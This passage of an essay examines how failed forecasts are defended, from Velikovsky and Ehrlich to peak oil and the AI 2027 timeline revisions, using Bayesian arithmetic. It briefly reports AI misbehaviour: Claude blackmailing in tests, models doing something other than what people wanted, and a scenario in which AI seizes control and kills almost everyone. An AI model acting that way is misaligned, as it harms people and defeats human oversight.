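Grünbaum also found a flaw in Popper's idea that a good rescue adds to what a theory tells us. Adams and Le Verrier replaced the assumption that there were seven planets with the assumption that there were eight, rather than simply adding a planet to Newton's system. The seven-planet version had made its own definite prediction, that nobody would ever see Neptune. Worrall therefore counts the *correct* predictions a change adds, excluding the data used to make it.

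Worrall's clearest example of an ad hoc revision comes from Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that Venus had once been a comet whose close approaches to the earth parted the Red Sea and brought down the walls of Jericho. Several cultures that kept good records at the time mentioned no such upheaval. Velikovsky said the shock had given them collective amnesia. He attributed amnesia to exactly those cultures whose records failed to mention the comet, so the omissions could not also count as evidence of amnesia.

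Schindler doubts that independent evidence alone determines whether a hypothesis is ad hoc. Before Galle found Neptune, there was no independent evidence for it, yet astronomers did not regard the hypothesis as ad hoc, because a planet beyond Uranus was an ordinary thing to propose. On the other hand, a creationist might say that God planted fossils to test our faith. Every new fossil will fit that hypothesis, but few people would count it as evidence in the hypothesis's favour. For Schindler, a hypothesis is ad hoc when neither the theory nor our background knowledge gives us a reason to expect it.

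The disagreement with Grünbaum matters less in practice than it might seem, because both views require some reason to believe the rescue besides the fact that it saves the claim. A forecaster can accept that reason whether it comes from background knowledge or from a new test. But as the fossil example illustrates, a rescue should get very little credit from more observations of the kind that prompted it.

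Even a rescue with some support should lower confidence in the claim. *On Not Counting the Cost* (2014) explains ad hocness in terms of probability. A claim becomes less probable if it can survive only with an assumption that was unlikely to begin with, and its rivals need no such assumption. The title refers to the mistake of adopting the assumption and still believing the claim as firmly as before.

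Suppose a claim starts at 50% and then one of its predictions fails. If the claim was false, the failure had an 80% chance of happening. If the claim was true, the failure could happen only if an extra assumption was right, and that assumption had a 10% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.80, so the claim falls to 11%. If the assumption had a 70% chance of being right, the claim would fall only to 47%. Someone who adopts the 10% assumption and still puts the claim at 50% has ignored how unlikely the assumption was.

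### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent many years collecting forecasts from professional observers of world politics and going back to them when the results were in. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a chapter that came out of this work, examines how the experts who had been wrong defended themselves. Four defences were common:

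- **Off on timing.** The event has not happened yet, but it will.
- **It almost happened.** A small accident prevented it.
- **Outside shock.** Something from beyond the forecaster's field changed the conditions.
- **The right mistake.** The forecast was wrong, but an error in the other direction would have been worse.

Any of these can be true, but only the last defends the decision to give a warning while leaving open whether the warning was correct. Similarly, a doctor may be right to order a scan for a tumour that the patient turns out not to have.

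Tetlock (1998) also found, in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, that many experts used the same kind of argument selectively. They tended to reject the suggestion that history had nearly gone another way when it threatened their account of the past, but accepted it when it turned a failed forecast into a near miss. The effect was strongest in people who liked simple explanations and disliked leaving questions open. Tetlock's later book *Expert Political Judgment*, as summarised by the investment-research site CXO Advisory, used Bayes' rule as the standard for how far experts should have changed their minds. By that standard, many of those who had been wrong changed their minds too little.

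### The forecast of 1968

The biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, with help from his wife Anne, who wasn't credited on the cover. The world then had about 3.5 billion people, and its population was growing by around 2% a year. Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" regardless of any crash programmes, and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate".

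Unlike most warnings about AI, Ehrlich's gave a decade and a rough death toll, so people could check it. It was badly wrong. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in the 1970s, around a hundredth of what he had predicted. The world's death rate fell from roughly 13 per thousand people a year in the late 1960s to less than 11 by about 1980.

Food supply grew faster than population. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Real Population Bomb* puts the rise in food output per person at 26.5% in the forty years after the book. It adds that none of the famines in that time happened because world output fell behind population. The institute campaigns against regulation and has an interest in Ehrlich being wrong, but United Nations figures also show output per person rising. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million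 in 1970.

### Sorting the Ehrlichs' defences

The Ehrlichs answered their critics in a 2009 essay, *The Population Bomb Revisited*. They conceded some errors but still thought the book had been right about the underlying problem. Some of their defences are much better than others.

| Defence | Kind | Support apart from the failed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| New crops and methods raised harvests more than most experts had expected | Outside shock | Strong: harvest records show it |
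| The book's scenarios were stories, not predictions | Denies making the forecast | Good for the scenarios, none for the opening lines |
| The scenarios were wrong mainly about timing, because the world was more resilient than it seemed | Off on timing | Little: the main sign of resilience is that famine did not come |
| Perhaps 300 million people have died of hunger and related diseases since 1968 | Changes what counts | The deaths are real, but the forecast was about something else |
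| The scenarios raised problems that people should have been thinking about | The right mistake | Some, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast was true |

The defence about harvests deserves the most attention. The Green Revolution combined new varieties of wheat and rice with fertiliser and irrigation. Forty years after *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich said in a Publishers Weekly interview, *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, that the Green Revolution had been more successful than the Ehrlichs expected and that there was more food as a result. Nobody disputes this, and many agricultural experts in 1968 were nearly as gloomy as Ehrlich.

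But even a reader who accepts this defence should lose much of their confidence in Ehrlich's central claim, that population growth would outrun the food supply and kill people on an enormous scale. Ehrlich had said that no crash programme could prevent mass famine, not just that famine was likely unless farming improved, so his version of the claim made what then happened very unlikely. Suppose a reader in 1968 gave the claim even odds. A quiet 1970s might have had a 95% chance if the claim was false and, on Ehrlich's wording, perhaps a 5% chance if it was true, so the reader should have ended the decade at 5%. A more cautious author who gave a quiet decade a 40% chance could have kept the reader at 30%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reader given the same explanation by the cautious author would lose much less confidence.

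The Green Revolution defence could also have led to a new prediction. Norman Borlaug, who bred many of the new wheat varieties, said when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 that they had given humanity "a breathing space". If the gains had only postponed the disaster, famine on the scale of Ehrlich's forecast should have followed once they slowed. No such famine has come in the half-century since, although the population has passed 8 billion. A defender could ask for still more time, but that request should be judged by the same rules as other missed dates.

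The figure of 300 million deaths is weak support for Ehrlich's forecast, because he predicted that the death rate would rise, and it fell. The figure also covers forty years, while the forecast covered ten, and it includes deaths from diseases made worse by long-term hunger as well as from starvation in famines. Hunger was already killing large numbers of people before 1968.

A defender could also say that disaster almost happened. Bad harvests between 1972 and 1974 ran down the world's grain stocks, and the price of wheat more than doubled. This is evidence that the food supply was less secure than the long-term averages suggest. But the shortages came nowhere near causing hundreds of millions of deaths, and anyone who uses this argument should be equally willing to consider that the Green Revolution nearly happened sooner. The Ehrlichs' supporters sometimes say that the warnings helped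 prevent the disaster. That claim raises a separate problem, which Y2K illustrates better.

The failed prediction is hardly evidence against the more modest claim that rapid population growth makes hunger and environmental damage harder to deal with, because that claim gave no reason to expect hundreds of millions of deaths in the 1970s. But people who retreat to the modest claim should say that they have given up the stronger one.

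### A bet on five metals

Critics of Ehrlich often cite a bet that he lost to the economist Julian Simon, who argued that human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose $200 worth each of copper, chrome, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay them the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, and they would pay him if it had fallen. The price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

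How much we can learn from Simon's win depends on how often he would have won in other decades. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, ran the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods, with an average return of 10.5%. He would also have won 59% of 25-year bets. The 1980s were among the fifteen worst decades for his side.

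Those figures make Ehrlich's position look stronger than it was. Periods that start one year apart share nine of their ten years, so the 98 results amount to only about ten separate decades. The data also end in 2007, during a boom in metal prices. McClintick and Emmett, whom Kiel and colleagues cite, had earlier found that Simon would have won five of the ten decades of the twentieth century by large margins, and the century as a whole. In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski treat the bet as an investment. They think Simon took an unnecessary risk by letting Ehrlich choose only five metals. But they think Ehrlich would also have lost in the 1980s with a more varied selection, so Simon was lucky mainly in the timing.

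A rough calculation shows that the result should have settled little. Suppose metal prices rise in 61% of decades when the world is not running out of resources, as they did in the periods Kiel and colleagues examined, and in 70% of decades when it is. The second figure is a guess. Simon's win then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.39, or about 0.77, which lowers a 50% probability that resources are running out to 43%. A win for Ehrlich would have raised it to 53%. Either result is weak evidence because prices depend on too many other things, such as recessions, speculation and cartels. The price of tin, for example, collapsed in 1985 when an international body that had been supporting it ran out of money.

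The bet also tested a different claim from the one in *The Population Bomb*. Metal prices can rise or fall whether or not people are starving, so the death rate in the 1970s is much stronger evidence against Ehrlich's forecast than the outcome of the bet.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new set of bets, many of them on environmental trends such as rising temperatures and carbon dioxide. Simon refused them all. *Truth Serum*, a later discussion of the offer, quotes him as saying the bets were not really about human well-being. He compared himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics and whose opponents want to bet on something else. His objection had some merit, but it also applied to his earlier bet on the price of tungsten, which is not a measure of human well-being either.

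### Five tests for a rescue

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any rescue:

1. **Did anyone state or clearly imply it before the failure?** The Ehrlichs could point to a warning in the book that its scenarios would not come true exactly as written. They had no such warning for the opening lines.
2. **Does it have evidence of its own?** Harvest records supported the Green Revolution defence, while Velikovsky's amnesia had only the missing records that it was meant to explain.
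3. **Does it predict something new?** Le Verrier could tell Galle where to point the telescope. The prediction should also concern something different from the result that caused the trouble.
4. **Has the claim lost some probability?** The loss should be large if the rescue depends on something its supporters had thought very unlikely.
5. **Would the same people accept the excuse from the other side?** Tetlock's experts often failed here.

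A rescue doesn't have to pass all five tests. There was little direct evidence for Neptune until Galle looked, and nobody may have thought of a true explanation beforehand. But a rescue that came only after the failure, has no evidence of its own and predicts nothing is no reason to keep the old estimate. Asking about the other side is mainly a check on the person making the judgement, since both sides can accept the same bad excuse.

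### Five rescues in the argument about AI

Three of the rescues in the table help people worried about AI, and the last two help sceptics. For each rescue, the table gives a prediction that would make it testable and a similar excuse an opponent might use.

| Rescue | What its user should predict | A similar excuse from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| "It was not capable enough yet" | Serious harm once AI reaches a named level of ability | "AI has not cured most diseases because it is not capable enough yet" |
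| "We were right but early" | Harm by a new date that will not move again | "AI will hit a plateau, only later than we said" |
| "This method of building AI differs from the one we meant" | More of the feared behaviour as developers adopt the feared method | "We said chatbots were safe, and the AI that attacked was not a chatbot" |
| "That is not real reasoning" | Failure on new problems that require reasoning | "That is not real good behaviour, only an imitation of it" |
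| "That benchmark never mattered" | High scores with little change in what AI can do in practice | "That safety test never mattered" |

One explanation for the absence of catastrophe is that AI systems were not yet capable enough. This was not made up after the fact, since Bostrom warned in 2014, well before today's chatbots, that an AI might behave well while it was weak. METR also gave limited capabilities as its main reason for agreeing that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the explanation is useless if the only sign that a system lacks the dangerous ability is that it has done no harm. Velikovsky made the same mistake when he used collective amnesia to explain why records of his catastrophes were missing. People who use the explanation should name the ability they have in mind, such as running a company for a year without help. If they had named a proof of the Riemann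 hypothesis, and an AI produced one without catastrophe, they would have to become somewhat less confident in their argument before naming something harder.

"Right but early" is hard to defend in 2026, because many AI abilities have arrived sooner than forecasters expected. A delay in the technology would explain a delay in the harm, but not for someone who predicted catastrophe by 2026 on the assumption that AI would be about as capable as it now is. That person has to explain why these capabilities haven't led to catastrophe. Perhaps companies are slow to give AI control of important systems, or perhaps safety training works better than expected. If the reason is safety training, the person should lower their estimate of long-run risk as well as move the predicted date.

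The excuse about methods rests on an undisputed fact. Many older arguments imagined programmers writing a goal into a machine, while language models first learn from an enormous quantity of human text. That makes the excuse more like the appeal to Neptune than the appeal to collective amnesia. It also leads to the prediction that the old problems should return as developers rely more on training by trial and error, in which a system learns whatever earns it a reward. The evidence so far is mixed. Models have misbehaved in tests and in at least one real incident, but Kutasov and colleagues mostly blamed Claude's blackmail on gaps in its safety training, not on rewards for bad behaviour.

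This revision also narrows the argument, and the risk estimate should reflect that. Suppose someone put the risk from powerful AI at 40%, however people built it, and now applies that figure only to systems trained mainly by trial and error. If there is a 50% chance that powerful AI will be trained this way, and other kinds carry a 10% risk, the total risk is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%, or 25%. Someone who makes this distinction but keeps the total at 40% has not accounted for the lower risk from other kinds of systems.

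Sceptics who say that AI does not really reason can mean either that it lacks understanding or that it will fail at difficult tasks. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could follow rules for handling Chinese symbols, and give perfect answers, without understanding any Chinese. His argument never implied that machines would fail at difficult tasks, so their success does not count against it. For the same reason, it does not show that they are safe, since a system that breaks into a power station does the same damage whether or not it understands what it is doing.

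Other sceptics meant that AI would fail on problems unlike its training data, and for a time they had good evidence. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found that adding an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems sharply lowered the scores of the models they tested. This independent test supported the rescue. But the rescue also implied that AI would not solve deep problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, and the Riemann proof refuted that version. Sceptics can retreat to the view that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the answers. This position is reasonable, and it yields the prediction that AI will remain much weaker where nobody can check its work quickly.

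Whether someone can fairly say that a benchmark never mattered depends mostly on what they said before AI passed it. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project said in advance that the solution of a famous mathematical problem would barely change their median estimate of the risk. They can fairly keep their estimates much the same after the Riemann proof, and so can the worried participants, who had said much the same thing. But when FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, leading models could solve fewer than 2% of its problems. Anyone who cited that figure as a sign of AI's limits can't dismiss the 94% that models reached two years later without some new reason, such as proof that the answers had leaked into the training data.

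People worried about AI risk also dismiss good test results, sometimes rightly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on the blackmail tests after training on imitations of them, but did worse in unfamiliar situations. A sceptic should have to provide the same kind of separate evidence before discounting a score in mathematics.

Lakatos's advice to look at the whole series makes it easier to compare the two sides. Sceptics about AI's abilities have often replaced a failed prediction with a new one, such as that AI would master games but not language, or school exercises but not research. To the sceptics' credit, these predictions were testable, but they have kept failing, and a sceptic who has made several of them should now put much less trust in the next. People worried about AI have been right about some of their more specific expectations, including that an AI would sometimes know what people wanted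 and do something else. But their central prediction of catastrophe has not come true, and they have rarely said how capable AI would have to become before the absence of catastrophe counted heavily against them.

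## Moving a missed date: peak oil and AI 2027

Someone who defends a failed forecast as "right but early" has to name a new date. A forecaster who updates honestly will usually need to do this, though critics often take it as a sign of bad faith. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster estimates how likely some AI capability is to arrive in each of the coming years, as in the middle column below. Two years then pass without the capability arriving.

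| When the capability arrives | Estimate at the start of 2025 | Estimate at the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | did not happen |
| 2026 | 15% | did not happen |
| 2027 | 20% | 27% |
| 2028 | 15% | 20% |
| 2029 | 10% | 13% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 15% | 20% |
| 2035 or later | 10% | 13% |
| Never | 5% | 7% |

The forecaster gets the right-hand column by crossing out the first two rows and scaling up the rest until they add to 100%, as with the empty desk drawers. The *mode*, the most likely year, is still 2027. The *median*, the date by which the forecaster puts the chance of arrival at 50%, moves from 2028 to 2029. A forecaster who kept the median at 2028 would be treating two quiet years as a sign that progress was speeding up.

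The expected wait may never get shorter. If an event has a 3.4% chance of happening in any year, given that it hasn't happened yet, the chance that it happens within the next twenty years is always 50%. A forecaster could therefore say every year that fusion power is twenty years away, as the joke goes, without contradiction. But the probability they give for any fixed deadline must fall as years pass without the event. If in 2025 they give it a 50% chance of happening by 2045, then in 2035, after ten years without it, they must lower that chance to 29%.

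Few forecasters know the hazard that precisely, so a miss should also make them doubt their estimate of the pace. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a fast theory, in which the event has a 13% chance of happening each year, and a slow theory, in which it has a 1.4% chance. Their median wait is about 13 years. After five quiet years, the probability of the fast theory has fallen to 35% and the median wait has grown to about 21 years, so the predicted date has moved by more than 13 years. A forecaster who is unsure of the pace and moves the date by only one year for each year that passes is leaving out most of the update. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similarly large revision in 1999, when he moved his 1988 prediction of human-level AI from 2010 to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

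### When a forecast drifts

A median date can move later every year for good reasons. But by conservation of expected evidence, the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date should not drift in a direction the forecaster can predict. In the table, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 falls from 60% to 47% after two years without an arrival. At the start, however, there was also a 25% chance of an arrival in those two years, which would have raised the probability to 100%, so the expected change was zero.

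*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a way to check whether someone changes their mind too much, even if nobody knows what the right estimate was at any point. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the estimate. *Uncertainty* is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimate, so it is greatest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the average movement between the first estimate and the final answer must equal the uncertainty at the start.

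They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads is 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the estimate falls to zero and stays there, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is also 0.1875.

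Someone whose estimate keeps swinging between 30% and 70% is therefore probably making a mistake, because each swing should come with learning, and they are no closer to an answer. Proving the mistake from one forecast takes many swings. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, which would take seventeen swings of 40 percentage points. The test is much more sensitive with many forecasts. They applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 political events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the forecasters' gains in certainty could justify. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount.

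This test requires probabilities, but most public arguments about AI forecasts are about dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster with the right starting beliefs. A median date can also move a lot after a small change in belief. If someone gives 51% to AI arriving by 2030 and 49% to its arriving after 2100, moving two percentage points from the first to the second shifts the median by more than seventy years. The test is also poor at detecting slow drift in one direction, for which Augenblick and Rabin recommend other methods.

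*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in experiments and market data that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster with both habits might revise a date after every new AI model and still be too slow to accept that the whole approach was wrong. Peak oil forecasters made something like the second mistake.

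### Peak oil

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell, forecast when oil production would begin its final decline. He reasoned that production of any finite resource starts at zero, rises and eventually returns to zero, and that the area under the curve cannot exceed the total that people can recover. He drew the 1956 curves by hand and later gave them a formula, the logistic curve:

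output per year = *k* × *Q* × (1 − *Q* / *U*)

*Q* is the amount people have already pumped, *U* is the total they will ever recover, and *k* is the rate at which output grows in the early years. At first *Q* is tiny compared with *U*, and output grows by a nearly constant percentage. Growth slows as the oil runs down. Output peaks when half of *U* is gone, then falls as steeply as it rose.

Hubbert forecast the US peak using two estimates of total recoverable oil. Output would peak in about 1965 with 150 billion barrels and in about 1970 with 200 billion. American output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. The forecast made Hubbert famous, and he deserved much of the credit, since many in the industry had expected growth to continue. But only the larger estimate gave the right year, and actual output in 1970 was about 17% above that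 curve.

His forecast for the world was much less accurate. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and predicted a peak of 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000. The world passed that rate in the late 1960s, and in 2000 it produced more than twice as much. In 1974 Hubbert moved the world peak to 1995. In 1998 "The End of Cheap Oil", a *Scientific American* article by Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, forecast that conventional oil would probably peak before 2010. Campbell, a geologist, had previously expected a peak in the 1990s, and in the years after the article he named several dates between 2005 and 2010. Kenneth Deffeyes, a former colleague of Hubbert's, picked Thanksgiving Day 2005, partly as a joke.

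Then American output began to rise again. Drillers had learned to combine horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, and years of high oil prices made the method profitable in shale. In 2018 annual output passed the 1970 record. It reached about 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, when world supply of oil and similar liquids was above 100 million barrels a day.

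The main fault was in *U*. Hubbert and his successors treated it as a geological fact that a careful expert could estimate once, but the amount of oil people can recover also depends on price and technology. The United States has now pumped well over 200 billion barrels, Hubbert's higher estimate for the country, and the world has pumped more than the 1,250 billion he estimated for it.

The predicted date depended far more on *U* than on small differences in method. Campbell and Laherrère estimated that the world had used 800 billion barrels and had about 1,000 billion left. The halfway point was therefore 900 billion barrels, which the world would reach in only four years at 25 billion barrels a year. Two years later the US Geological Survey estimated a total of about 3,000 billion barrels, which put the halfway point 700 billion barrels away, or about 25 years at a slightly higher rate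 of use. A range for *U* that reflected this uncertainty would have given a range of dates several decades wide.

Forecasters were right to move the date later after each miss, but they mostly adjusted the total, redrew the curve and presented the new peak with about as much confidence as the old one. This kind of drift violates conservation of expected evidence. If estimates of *U* have risen at almost every revision, a forecaster can predict that the next one will rise too, and should raise the current estimate to allow for that. They should also have given more weight to the possibility that the amount of oil in the ground would not limit output until far in the future.

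The one good defense of peak oil is that Campbell and Laherrère wrote about conventional oil, which excludes most shale oil. In 2010 the International Energy Agency judged that conventional crude had peaked in 2006, so they may have been right about that category. But readers cared about the forecast because it implied that oil would soon become scarce, and drivers can burn petrol from shale as easily as any other. Some analysts now expect oil output to peak because drivers will switch to electric cars, but such a peak would not vindicate Hubbert's method, which was about supply.

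### What AI 2027 predicted

The best-documented series of moved dates in the debate about AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, gives a detailed scenario in which an AI company automates coding early in 2027, then automates AI research, and ends the year with AI far better than people at every mental task. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI takes control and kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down just enough to survive.

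The year in the title was the mode of the forecasts, and the medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing but had moved to 2028 by publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said the group kept the earlier year because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely one, "and because it would be annoying to change". It suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th percentile case for speed, with about four in five possible futures slower. Eli Lifland, who did much of the forecasting, also said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the story back a year or two would have taken a lot of work.

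The group has since published forecasts for several milestones, which are easy to mix up when comparing forecasts. An *automated coder* is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman researcher* is good enough for the company to rely on it instead of the best human researchers. A *top-expert AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The table gives medians for Kokotajlo (K) and Lifland (L) unless otherwise noted.

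| Date of forecast | Automated coder | Superhuman researcher | Top-expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | L: 2030, for a slightly stronger milestone | – | K: 2028; L: 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | – | – | K: end of 2029; L: 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | K: 2030; L: 2035 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | K: 2030, soon revised to late 2029; L: 2032 | K: 2031 | K: December 2030; L: January 2035 |
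| April 2026 | K: mid-2028; L: mid-2030 | – | Both about 18 months earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | K: November 2027; L: January 2030 | K: end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | – | All authors: probably in 2027 | All authors: 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows a different pattern before 2025. Lifland's median forecast for top-expert AI was 2060 in 2021, then moved earlier five times in a row, to 2031. Kokotajlo's moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. A run of large moves in one direction can be bad luck, but it suggests that both forecasters were slow to accept how fast AI was improving, for years before anyone mocked their forecasts as too bold.

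### How newspapers read the revisions

When the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its date for the end of the world. The group lists the errors in those reports. Some implied that it had been confident about 2027. Others, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared the old mode with a new median, or with the model's output at its middle settings, which made the change look larger than it was. Several also attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings. The group says, in the comments on a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that it wrote to each publication and that the only one to reply denied any mistake.

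The errors persisted after the correction. In October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. According to the group's own record, his median for top-expert AI moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, less than half as far. The group had moved its dates earlier again by the time the article appeared.

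The group deserves part of the blame, as it partly admits. It chose a title with a year earlier than its authors' medians and did not display the medians prominently. Readers who remembered only the title could reasonably think the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. A forecaster who wants to be judged fairly after a miss should put the median and a range next to the most vivid date.

### Why the dates moved later in 2025

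Nine months without the capability can explain only a small part of the shift between April 2025 and January 2026. Most of the rest came from repairs to the forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* compares the old and new versions at Lifland's middle settings, for a *superhuman coder*, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. The date moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the group divides the five years among four causes:

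| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates for various settings, mostly about progress on coding tasks | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

In the second row, about seven months of delay came from AI systems improving more slowly than expected on one measure. The two-year item came partly from a bug and partly from the group's unnoticed assumption that discoveries do not get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

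Outside critics had found a serious problem in the spring 2025 model. It relied on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In one version of the model, the horizon first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together therefore take 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite before 2029 whatever its starting point. Even an AI that could manage only a few billionths of a second of work would be on course to become a superhuman coder. The group still thinks that growth should speed up in some way, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. That supports some curve that bends upwards, but gives little reason to choose 10%.

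The delay was a principled revision, since the group found errors, some with its critics' help, published the corrections and revised its dates to match. Lifland lengthened their median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, citing the corrections and signs that AI tools could slow programmers down. But the corrections were also large enough to show that the original model deserved little trust. Lifland had allowed for this by choosing a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, later than the model's output.

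### Grading the scenario

Because the scenario named many quantities and dates, the group could measure how far actual progress had fallen behind it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best AI system scored 74.5% on a well-known test of software repair in mid-2025, when the scenario had expected 85%, but OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. If progress continued at that 65% pace, the change from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027.

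Benchmark scores and data centres accounted for most of the 65%. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. This is a strong criticism, because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and data centres can grow on schedule without any such effect. An AI 2027 co-author replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a test score, but it does not measure uplift.

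By August the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the improvement was real, but according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group had also dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and changed how it graded uplift. Dropping a past miss raises the average. The group also acknowledged in the update that some events the scenario predicted for mid-2026 had not happened. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and leading American companies were not secure against the attackers the scenario said they could resist.

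### The moves earlier in 2026

In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed evidence that would change his forecast. He thought AI progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, so he would expect AI sooner if benchmark trends continued or sped up. Fourfold or greater growth in AI companies' revenue in 2026 would also point to earlier dates, while twofold growth or less would point to later ones.

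The slowdown did not come, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported faster progress on coding than expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland chose 4.5. That part of the revision followed a rule Kokotajlo had announced beforehand, but another part left more to his judgment. He cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He may have been right, but the same discretion would let a forecaster raise the requirement after a disappointing result.

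In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if the same person chose the settings for all three. The group acknowledged that it might have favoured settings that fitted its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results while choosing.

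The same update clarified that the forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which the authors had not previously agreed on. The assumption is sensible, since forecasting technology should not also require predicting legislation. But it makes later forecasts harder to compare with earlier ones, and if 2027 ends without a superhuman researcher, someone may excuse the missed date by saying that companies had been holding back. The group should state now what kind of slowdown would violate the assumption.

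The forecasters also differed in how likely they thought a long delay was. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030, while Halstead's 90% date was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070. If the automated coder has not arrived by mid-2030, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, Kokotajlo should lose much more confidence in his way of forecasting than Lifland should.

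### The observation with a chance below 4%

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR spent eleven weeks studying progress inside Anthropic. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at roughly 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

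Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore progressing at about 1.7 times its historical rate. That figure is the historical rate plus 80% of the extra speed, which was 0.9 times the historical rate. This pace was five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even under the group's most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings.

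A result this unlikely under a model should reduce confidence in the model. Suppose the group had been 80% sure that its model was roughly right, and had given such a speed-up a 30% chance if the model was badly wrong. Its confidence in the model should then fall from 80% to about 35%. These figures are invented, and the update assumes that the 1.7 is correct. METR's guess about AI's share could be too high. If the true acceleration was only 1.1, at the bottom of its wider range, AI's contribution would be 1.08, leaving little speed-up to explain.

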